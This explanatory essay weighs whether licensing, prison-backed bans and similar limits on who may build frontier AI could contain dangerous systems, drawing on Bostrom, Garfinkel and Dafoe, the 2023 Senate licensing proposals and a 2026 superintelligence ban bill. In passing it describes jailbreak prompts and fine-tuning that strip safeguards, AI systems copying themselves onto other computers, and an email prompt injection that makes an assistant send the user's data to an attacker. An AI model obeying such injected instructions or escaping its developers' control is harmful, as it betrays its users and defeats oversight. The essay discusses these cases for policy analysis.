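# Whether limiting who may build advanced AI could contain dangerous systems

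## Why safeguards in most AI systems may not be enough

Companies that offer advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually build in safeguards, which are features of a model or the service around it that make it refuse or avoid harmful actions. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to make a nerve agent. But a safeguard in one system does nothing about another system that somebody else builds without one. For this reason, researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed limits on who may build the most capable systems. These include licences (official permission that a developer must get before training, releasing or exporting a model), bans backed by prison terms, export controls on AI chips, and a treaty among all countries.

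Most developers would probably obey such rules. The hard case is a person, group, company or state determined to build or use a dangerous system despite the law. How much one such actor matters depends partly on how people make and copy AI models, and partly on how much harm a single dangerous system can do among many safer ones.

### Training, copying and altering a model

An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To set them, a training program feeds the model text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual word more likely. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, takes thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist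 Yoshua Bengio gave 10,000 chips as the size of a typical training cluster, and clusters have since grown much larger.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes less computing power than training it. The weights stay fixed, and the computer only calculates the model's response to each input. A handful of chips can run a large model, and a laptop can run a small one.

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, because its weights are just a file. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The expense is in training, which finds the right values for the weights, and anyone who gets the file gets the result without paying for that training. Bengio adds that an AI system could copy itself onto any number of computers it can access.

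Anyone who has a model's weights can change them. A short round of further training on new examples can weaken or remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. Often even that is unnecessary. Bengio notes that within months of ChatGPT's release, people had found prompts that got around its restrictions, and he expected that any hacker would soon be able to add their own instructions to a freely available model. Other safeguards, such as filters that screen requests or staff who close suspicious accounts, are separate from the weights, so they don't cover copies run outside the company. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), it cannot recall the copies.

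An unconstrained system is a capable AI system that never had safeguards or has lost them. An actor can train one, which takes great resources, or obtain someone else's model weights and remove the safeguards, which takes few. Limiting who may build advanced AI blocks the second route only if the lawful builders keep others from obtaining their weights.

### The argument from a single unconstrained system

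The blogger dynomight, in *The second system problem*, tells the story in miniature. One careful person solves the very hard problem of making an AI that would never hurt anyone, and builds it. A second person sees how useful it is, makes another one carelessly, and everyone dies. The first person's success did not prevent the second person's failure. Spelled out, this universality argument (safety has to hold for every system, and not merely for most) has three steps:

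1. Several actors can build or obtain a dangerously capable system.
2. At least one of them will leave out the safeguards or remove them.
3. One such system is enough for grave harm.

If all three conditions hold at the same time, good safeguards in most AI systems do not prevent the harm. Rejecting this conclusion means disputing at least one of the conditions.

The second step could happen with or without malicious intent. Bengio thinks the fastest route would be for someone to deliberately build a destructive system once the method is available. He also describes armies and companies that give their systems more autonomy because it makes them stronger, and that discover too late what the systems will do with it.

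Some simple probability shows how much the number of actors matters. Suppose each of n actors has the same chance p of producing an unconstrained system in a given year, and suppose their decisions are independent. One actor refrains with probability 1 − p, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one does not refrain is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1% a year, the chance is about 10% with ten actors, 63% with a hundred, and more than 99.99% with a thousand. Adding years has the same effect as adding actors, so ten actors over ten years have the same 63% chance as a hundred actors in one year.

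Licensing lowers n, the number of actors able to build advanced AI. Penalties lower p, each actor's yearly chance of building it without safeguards. Research that makes safeguards cheaper also lowers p, because builders then gain less by leaving them out. When p is small, the chance that at least one actor builds without safeguards depends roughly on n times p. With a hundred actors at 1% each, halving either number lowers that chance from 63% to about 40%. With a thousand actors, penalties would have to cut p to about one in ten thousand to keep the overall yearly chance under 10%.

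The formula assumes that actors drop safeguards independently of one another, which is probably false. AI developers read the same papers, watch the same rivals and sometimes start from the same open-weight model. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody would drop the safeguards, and that in the tenth a war or a commercial race raises every actor's chance to 10%. Each actor's average yearly chance is still 1%, but for a hundred actors the yearly chance of at least one unconstrained system is now about 10%, instead of the 63% the formula gave. This lower figure is less reassuring than it looks, because about ten such systems appear together in the bad year. The formula also gives every actor the same p, which matters a good deal for whether bans backfire.

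### Good intentions and the unilateralist's curse

Even among responsible people, p need not be close to zero. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine a group in which each member can take some step alone, wants only the common good, and forms an honest but imperfect estimate of the step's value. The step happens if a single member judges it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. The larger the group, the further that estimate tends to lie above the truth.

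Their model uses the same formula, but p is now the chance that one member mistakes a harmful step for a good one. If the step's true value is −1 and members' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each member has about a 16% chance of making that mistake. With four members, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

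A penalty for causing harm does little to deter a developer who sincerely believes that their AI system is safe, because they don't expect to cause any. A licence takes the judgement away from the most optimistic builder and gives it to someone else, an advantage that the arithmetic of n and p does not capture. Bostrom and colleagues similarly recommend that people in this position defer to existing laws and institutions or to a vote. They also recognise a gap in this approach. If every person defers to national law, the same problem reappears among nations, and the country that thinks best of the project is the one most likely to permit it. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse where everyone must consent, since one signatory can stop a treaty from taking effect by refusing to ratify it.

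Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped, and it is "not at all clear" that a rule of conformity would have done more good than harm over history. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes up that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures. Neither side has a count of cases. The objection is also weaker where a mistake would be irreversible, since the world survived the past mavericks who were wrong and could still benefit from those who were right.

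### Whether one system is enough

The argument depends most on the third step, which is also the least certain. Its best-known defence is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which begins with a thought experiment. Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Among the millions of people with access to these things, a few would destroy a city out of hatred, for extortion, or to see what would happen. Bostrom calls people who would act destructively even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". Penalties would not deter them, even if the police caught every offender, because they have already accepted the consequences.

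The more damage each use of a technology does, the harder the technology can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year of work. If they produce one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they produce a germ that can kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. Whether one AI system is enough to cause a catastrophe therefore depends on the worst thing that one system can do, which nobody has established.

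Bostrom estimates that halving the number of dangerous people would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%. The reduction is small because nobody knows whether catastrophe would take one such person or many thousands. If the possibilities are spread evenly over several powers of ten, halving the number covers less than a third of one power. Restricting materials works better, provided the materials are scarce. With AI, only some of them are. The chips for training a frontier model resemble enriched uranium, while the finished weights are more like glass and batteries, which are easy to get.

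Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and acting on it in full would require extraordinary sacrifices. Where the ingredients for an attack are widely available, his general remedy is policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare one. He describes a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck, and calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Bengio doubts that a government with such powers would prevent rogue AI, because it would focus on staying in power.

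Law-abiding owners of AI can also do a great deal with their systems, such as finding flaws in their own software before an intruder does. The thought experiment leaves this out, since law-abiding people in it can do nothing useful with their own glass and batteries. If a hundred lawful systems can outmatch one rogue system, the third step fails.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) provide the theory behind this reply in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, which examines what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. In their model of software, a program contains unknown flaws, each side finds a random selection of them in proportion to its effort, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, if a program has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker can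 expect to have 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 flaws that the defender missed. That number rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, falls back to 1.6 when each finds eight, and reaches zero when each finds all ten.

Defenders do even better in the model when they put in more effort than attackers, as they would if most computing power stayed in lawful hands. If defenders have found nine of the ten flaws, an intruder who finds one has only a one-in-ten chance that it is still usable. The two sides may also find the same flaws because they use similar tools, which helps defenders further. But the basic model assumes that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime and that a flaw is harmless once the defender knows of it. In practice, somebody has to write the repair and millions of people have to install it, so defenders need to be ahead by at least that long. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-run effect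 of automated flaw-finding ambiguous.

Their result does not extend to every kind of attack. It holds if fully defending any one point defeats an attack there, if defenders can eventually cover every point, if gaps remain until they do, and if an attack that fails at every point fails altogether. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because each interceptor has some chance of missing and a ship can hardly surround itself with a solid wall of missiles. If both sides double their stocks, twice as many missiles get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogen attacks and terrorism to later work, and a single success could matter most in those cases. The third step therefore looks weak for attacks on well-maintained software. It could still hold for biological attacks, where lawful AI systems would help only to the extent that they speed up detection and treatment in the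 physical world.

Some people go further and hope for a guardian, a safe and very powerful AI that would protect everyone from unsafe ones. dynomight points out that many ways of making an AI safe also make it a poor guardian. A system that only answers questions cannot stop one that acts, and a system with deliberately limited abilities may lose to one without limits. A guardian would therefore have to prevent anyone else from building advanced AI, keep its lead forever, or be safe without being less effective. The first option is itself a limit on who may build, enforced by an AI. But this argument assumes that the guardian and its rivals are roughly evenly matched. A rogue system with a hundredth of the guardian's computing power would have to gain an enormous amount from its lack of restraint to win.

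### Do bans leave the field to the least scrupulous?

A separate objection is that unconstrained systems are dangerous but a ban would not help. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), predicted that machines would exceed human intelligence within thirty years and argued that even a frightened world could not prevent it. Vinge wrote that every advance in automation has such great economic and military advantages that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He argued likewise that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly inferior to an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous kind.

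The argument returned in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* for an end to research on self-replicating technologies in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The dangers he foresaw included designer pathogens from college laboratories. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, shared many of these fears but rejected the remedy. He argued that abandoning whole fields would drive them underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners" such as terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, called Joy's proposal both unworkable and ethically appalling.

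A limit on who may build advanced AI achieves very little if it mainly stops careful developers, even if it stops nearly everyone. For example, if 99 careful developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of producing an unconstrained system, and one reckless developer has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 55%. If 90 of the careful developers obey a ban and the reckless one ignores it, that chance falls only to about 50%. Stopping only the reckless developer would lower it to about 9%.

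Kurzweil makes a stronger claim, that a broad ban makes matters worse. This can be true only if the ban stops careful developers from doing some good, most obviously defence. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, when fewer lawful systems look for flaws, more flaws are left for the intruder. Kurzweil's own test case, computer viruses, also suggests that defence matters. Viruses once looked capable of wrecking the networks on which they spread, but he estimated that defences kept the damage to far less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit of computers. He conceded that viruses seldom kill anyone, but replied that a deadlier threat would provoke a stronger response.

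Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil gives an example of a ban that had the effect they describe, and both assume that the "someone else" has the means. That assumption was fair for a future college laboratory, but it is less fair for a frontier model while training one still takes thousands of scarce chips, though the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. Kurzweil also did not oppose all limits. He favoured oversight by regulators and what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a ban on machines that can reproduce in the natural environment. He disagreed with Joy about how broad the prohibition should be.

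### Four kinds of determined actor

Whether "someone else" has the means depends on who it is. Bostrom separates individuals and small groups, whom better policing might stop, from states, which only some form of international government could stop. For AI, it is also useful to separate companies from small groups, because a company can do things that a small group cannot and is far easier to find.

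| Actor | Money | Skill | Exposure to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Enough for a few chips or a rented server | Can run and alter a published model, but cannot train a frontier model | Has a home, a job and one country's courts to fear, but is hard to notice |
| Criminal group | Enough to rent or steal a fair amount of computing power | Can hire specialists and may be able to steal weights | Already breaks the law, hides its members and prefers countries that will not extradite them |
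| Company | At the top end, enough to train a frontier model | Has the most experience of building such models | Has known offices, bank accounts and managers, and staff who may report it |
| State | The most, if it is a large one | Can recruit specialists or compel them to work | Controls its own courts, so other countries must rely on treaties, trade restrictions or force |

Motives vary within each row. Most hobbyists want, at worst, a model that does not refuse their requests, and most criminals want money, which gives them a reason to keep society functioning. The exceptions matter because of the third step. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, as Bostrom notes, and would likely have used them. Such groups resemble the criminals in money and skill, but the threat of prison deters them much less.

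Penalties most deter companies and hobbyists, who have something to lose and can be taken to court. Licensing mainly constrains companies, because other developers either wouldn't need a licence or wouldn't think of applying for one. A shortage of chips limits hobbyists and criminal groups whatever they think of the law, but only while they have to train models themselves, which they can avoid once a company publishes its model's weights or someone steals them.

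## The 2023 proposal to license developers of the most capable models

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate AI companies like his. In the questioning, which Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*, Senator Lindsey Graham noted that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence and asked whether AI tools should require one too. Altman said yes. When another senator asked what rules he would make, he first proposed a new agency that would license any effort to build AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted tests that a model must pass before release, such as one for whether it can copy itself out of the developer's computers, and audits by independent experts.

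Of the other witnesses, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs, while Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman asked more cautiously for "licensing or registration requirements". With registration alone, a government would know who is building a model but could not refuse permission, as it could with a licence.

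Altman told the senators that existing models did not need licensing, and that he had much more powerful future systems in mind. The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced on 8 September 2023 went further. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) reproduced its wording, which gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as an example of a model that would need a licence. The framework also required licences for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. An independent body would grant licences and audit applicants, and people could sue a company whose model harmed them, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023). Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year.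 Congress has not passed a licensing law, though its members have since introduced other bills, including one in 2026 to ban superintelligence.

### Why check a model before release?

The fullest argument for licensing came in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a paper by 24 researchers at AI companies, universities and think tanks. It described three problems that make frontier models hard to regulate after the fact.

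Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Some researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, and users find new abilities after release, for instance by asking the model to reason step by step or by connecting it to other software. A developer can therefore release a dangerous model without knowing.

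Safeguards on a released model are also unreliable. Anderljung and colleagues describe prompts that get around a model's restrictions, as well as an attack on an AI email assistant. In the attack, a message that looks harmless to the user contains hidden instructions, which the assistant follows by sending the user's data to the attacker.

Finally, a model's abilities spread beyond its developer. In February 2023 Meta offered approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though their copy was weaker than the original. Rivals can also catch up without a leak. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Anderljung and colleagues warn that their examples may not be typical.

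If all this is right, punishing a developer after the harm is done is too late, because criminals and hostile governments may already have the model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted safety standards for developers, registration and reporting so that officials know who is building what, and powers to make developers comply. A licence lets the regulator check compliance beforehand, whereas fines and public reprimands come only after a developer has broken a standard. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk work, and thought that requiring it for the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger justified.

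### From application to refusal

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) illustrates the licensing steps with Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft, which owned the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, would need a licence for those sites. OpenAI would need one licence to train a frontier model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A simpler scheme could use a single licence with conditions for every stage. Smith suggests the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy or a new agency as the regulator, but notes that any of them would struggle to find staff because most machine learning experts work in companies and universities.

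The law also has to say which models need a licence. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman how to decide this, Altman said the easiest way would be a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. He said a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents, would be harder to write but more accurate. A developer can calculate training compute in advance from the number of chips and weeks it plans to use, but can test for abilities only once the model exists.

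Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 operations as a possible threshold, which was probably more than any model had used at the time. They noted that better methods get more ability out of the same compute, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly capable models. One developer could also publish a model just below the threshold for another to train past it. Preventing this might require rules on publishing models that used only a tenth or a hundredth as much compute.

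Before training, the regulator would check the developer's defences against theft and its assessment of the risks. The model would be tested for dangerous abilities during and after training, with outside experts trying to make it misbehave. After release, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the tests, perhaps every three months. But Smith describes the science of such testing as still at an early stage. If dangerous abilities can stay hidden until after release, as the argument for licensing assumes, a model can pass every test and still be dangerous.

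Anderljung and colleagues sketch a scheme in which the regulator could match the restrictions on a model to its risks. A model without severe risks would be released with no special restrictions. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer would limit who receives the weights and watch for trouble for a year or so. If a model were both useful and dangerous, for example because it could help design new vaccines and also predict which germs would escape them, the developer would check customers' identities and restrict what they can do. A model that could design a pandemic germ and order its manufacture would stay unreleased, and the developer would guard the weights and consider deleting them.

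If a regulator refuses permission to release a model, the model stays on the developer's computers, where staff can use it and thieves can try to steal it. This is the main reason for licensing training as well as release. There are precedents in other US industries. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who keep certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

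### Developers who never apply

These steps all assume that the developer applies for a licence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed that assumption in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Malicious actors can train models without a licence, so governments would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. As training gets cheaper, they would have to monitor smaller runs too, which would require harsher surveillance and unprecedented cooperation between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most.

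The proposal notes that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, which means the cost halved about every 15 months. At this rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 million after a little over four years and $1 million after eight and a half. Costs have fallen faster for language models, so they would reach these prices sooner.

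Their other example was Falcon, one of the most capable open-weight language models of 2023, which they estimated would cost less than $1 million to train. Training took 384 Nvidia A100 chips 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate is correct only near the lowest price or with a bulk discount. Falcon was also far below the threshold of 10^26 operations that Anderljung and colleagues suggested. Even at full theoretical speed, those chips could have performed only about 6 × 10^23 operations in that time, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

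Training costs at the frontier have since risen. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, put the cost of GPT-4 at around $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and counted only five to ten US firms that made them. But Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls. OpenAI's small model o3-mini matched the company's full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. By mid-2025 Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek had replicated the approach behind o1, and a US licensing requirement would not have applied to DeepSeek.

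Which of these trends matters more depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, cheaper training will eventually let people who would never apply for a licence build one. But if the danger comes from a model's abilities being ahead of everyone else's defences, it stays with the few developers at the frontier, whom a regulator can find.

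Some developers might move abroad to avoid the rules. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use, since a company that leaves will still want to sell there. This would work on a business that wants customers in the country, but not on anyone who wants the model for their own use.

### Who would hold the licences?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, thought licensing could make society less safe. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, so a regulator concerned with safety would let the public use it only through a restricted service, while people inside the licensed companies had the full model. If AI becomes as powerful as some of its makers expect, those people would have a huge advantage over everyone else, including the governments regulating them. Rivals would then pay to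 train their own models or get the weights through theft, bribery or blackmail. The law-abiding majority would lack the best tools for defending themselves, much as Kurzweil feared they would under broad bans.

Howard preferred to support open-source models and regulate risky uses, arguing that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself because only its use does harm. But developing a model can create risk even if it is never released, because thieves or the developer's own staff can use it.

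Tom Wheeler oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves as chair of the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he recalled that broadcast licences originally served to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but that the industry gradually got these expectations weakened or dropped while keeping the protection from competitors that licences gave it. Wheeler wanted a new AI agency and enforceable standards for all providers, but no licensing. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected companies to capture their regulator. They added that when thousands of products depend on one licensed model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all.

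Supporters of licensing knew it could hurt competition. Altman wanted to exempt small companies, researchers and open-source projects, and Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies to help smaller developers comply. But an exemption for small models does little for a newcomer about to catch up with the leaders, because its models would then be large enough to need a license. Even without a licensing law, the high cost of training had narrowed the frontier to a handful of US firms by 2025. Licensing would probably damage competition most later, if it kept newcomers out once they could afford to train frontier models.

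### What a licence can do about the unlicensed

Wheeler also warned that open-weight models make "pirate AI" possible, just as cheap equipment makes illegal radio stations possible. The FCC locates illegal stations by sending out vehicles with direction-finding equipment, and one station it shut down was a laptop connected to a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. AI regulators could not use this method because a computer running a downloaded model does not broadcast a signal that reveals its location.

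A frontier training run is hard to hide. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so a run of 10^26 operations would take roughly 29,000 of them 100 days. Somebody has to sell or rent out the chips, supply the electricity and employ the engineers. If the data centre also needs a licence, as Smith proposes, its owner has a reason to ask what customers are doing. According to Crowell & Moring, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said at a hearing on the Blumenthal-Hawley framework that no country or company controls a "chokepoint" to AI. That is a good argument for involving other countries, but a government can still inspect the data centres on its own territory.

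A licensing law would also make it an offence to train a model without permission, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the model is dangerous. Without such a law, secretly training a dangerous model may break no law until the model does some harm. The threat of prosecution would mainly deter companies.

Even a delay of a few years could be valuable. Anderljung and colleagues compare it to security researchers keeping a newly found software flaw quiet until the maker has had time to repair it. The delay only helps if someone uses it, for example to repair software or to get companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. During those years, the cost of training already keeps the number of frontier developers low, so a licence would mainly make each of them more careful and harder to steal from. Once many people can afford to train a dangerous model, the licence alone would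 have to limit the number of developers, which it is poorly suited to do.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for entity-based regulation, in which rules for frontier AI apply to large developers as organisations, whatever models they build. Their main evidence against a compute threshold is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It performs better when it uses more computing power on each answer, which a threshold based on training does not measure. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Training compute is also becoming harder to define. For example, it is unclear whether the total should include failed runs that had to be restarted, or the computing power used to generate artificial training data.

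Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules could then deal with risks that no single model presents, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a valuable algorithm. They could be as light as a duty to publish information or as heavy as the licences and constant inspections at nuclear plants, so the approach does not rule out licensing. A company might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries, but courts can already treat related firms as one, and there are so few companies at the frontier that the split would be easy to spot.

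The spending threshold leaves out everyone below it, including a company that spends $900 million a year, a criminal group with stolen weights and a hobbyist who alters a downloaded model. It also doesn't cover foreign states, which do not answer to US regulators. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise that regulating the largest developers will not be enough if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer. Strict rules on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between rival governments. They are more confident about investing heavily to make critical infrastructure resilient to attack, which would probably require frontier models for the defence.

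## The 2026 bill to ban superintelligence and what prison terms can deter

The licensing plans of 2023 would have let approved developers keep building frontier models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would forbid anyone in the United States to build a superintelligence, roughly an AI that outperforms people at most mental work. Violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill's sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

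Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on Wednesday 23 September 2026, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the date as 3 September, but the sponsors only announced the bill that day. Their press release, Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not yet released the full text. The definition of superintelligence narrowed between the announcement and the introduction. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks. The later version requires a system to exceed people in most.

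The Senate bill, S. 5493, remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has already suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would cover only AI that designs and builds better AI.

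### A permanent ban, a pause and a new department

The bill defines superintelligence as any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would permanently ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system.

The bill would also ban less powerful systems that have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic." Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, quotes the bill's definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions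 deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and using it only inside the company would count as deploying it.

The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' summary defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. About 2,900 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that many operations in 100 days, based on the figure given earlier. The bill's threshold is a tenth of the one Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023, so the pause would affect many more developers than the handful at the frontier.

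The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Charters and approvals would work much like the licences proposed in 2023, except that no company could get permission to build a superintelligence.

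These conditions give the president considerable influence over how long the pause lasts. A president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, while one who liked AI could tell prosecutors to focus on other crimes. Even a government that wanted to fill the posts might struggle to find qualified staff.

The prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals acting on their own. Recklessness would be enough for a conviction. In US criminal law this usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended to break the ban. Companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. The sponsors also promise a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forcing the company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

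The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls, but the US pause would start whether or not other countries joined. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. Their objection resembles Vinge's argument that forbidding an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.

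### Would today's models be illegal?

Reason argues that the ban on precursor traits would outlaw AI that companies already use, and the evidence mostly supports this reading. The sponsors' press release of 23 September, reposted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, states that AI models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", which are both listed traits. In the same month Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "leading" means Claude could do most of a task from a brief instruction, under human supervision. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate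 on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, which is probably right for weaker models. But the strongest ones would be hard to defend in court after the law's sponsors had described them as having the forbidden traits. Casar seems to want this breadth, since he promises in his statement on the bill to "immediately halt" AI's capacity to replace humans in developing new AI.

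Reason also objects that the bill punishes people for what their systems could do rather than for harm the systems have done, but other criminal laws work this way too. Under a US statute, anyone who knowingly possesses the smallpox virus without authorisation faces at least 25 years in prison, even if nobody falls ill. However, a laboratory can test whether a vial contains smallpox, while there is no agreed test for whether AI "greatly" accelerates research or whether a trait could lead to superintelligence.

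This vagueness could give developers a reason not to test their models, if discovering that a model can hack into computers makes it a crime to keep the model. Prosecutors could argue that deliberately avoiding the test was reckless, but they would first have to learn that the developer had avoided it. A rule about computing power does not discourage testing in this way, because developers already know how much computing power they have used.

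Some critics reject the ban itself, not just its wording. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called it a profound mistake because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). It released that statement on the day the bill was announced, before the bill's text came out. The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' worries about superintelligence, praised them for taking it seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

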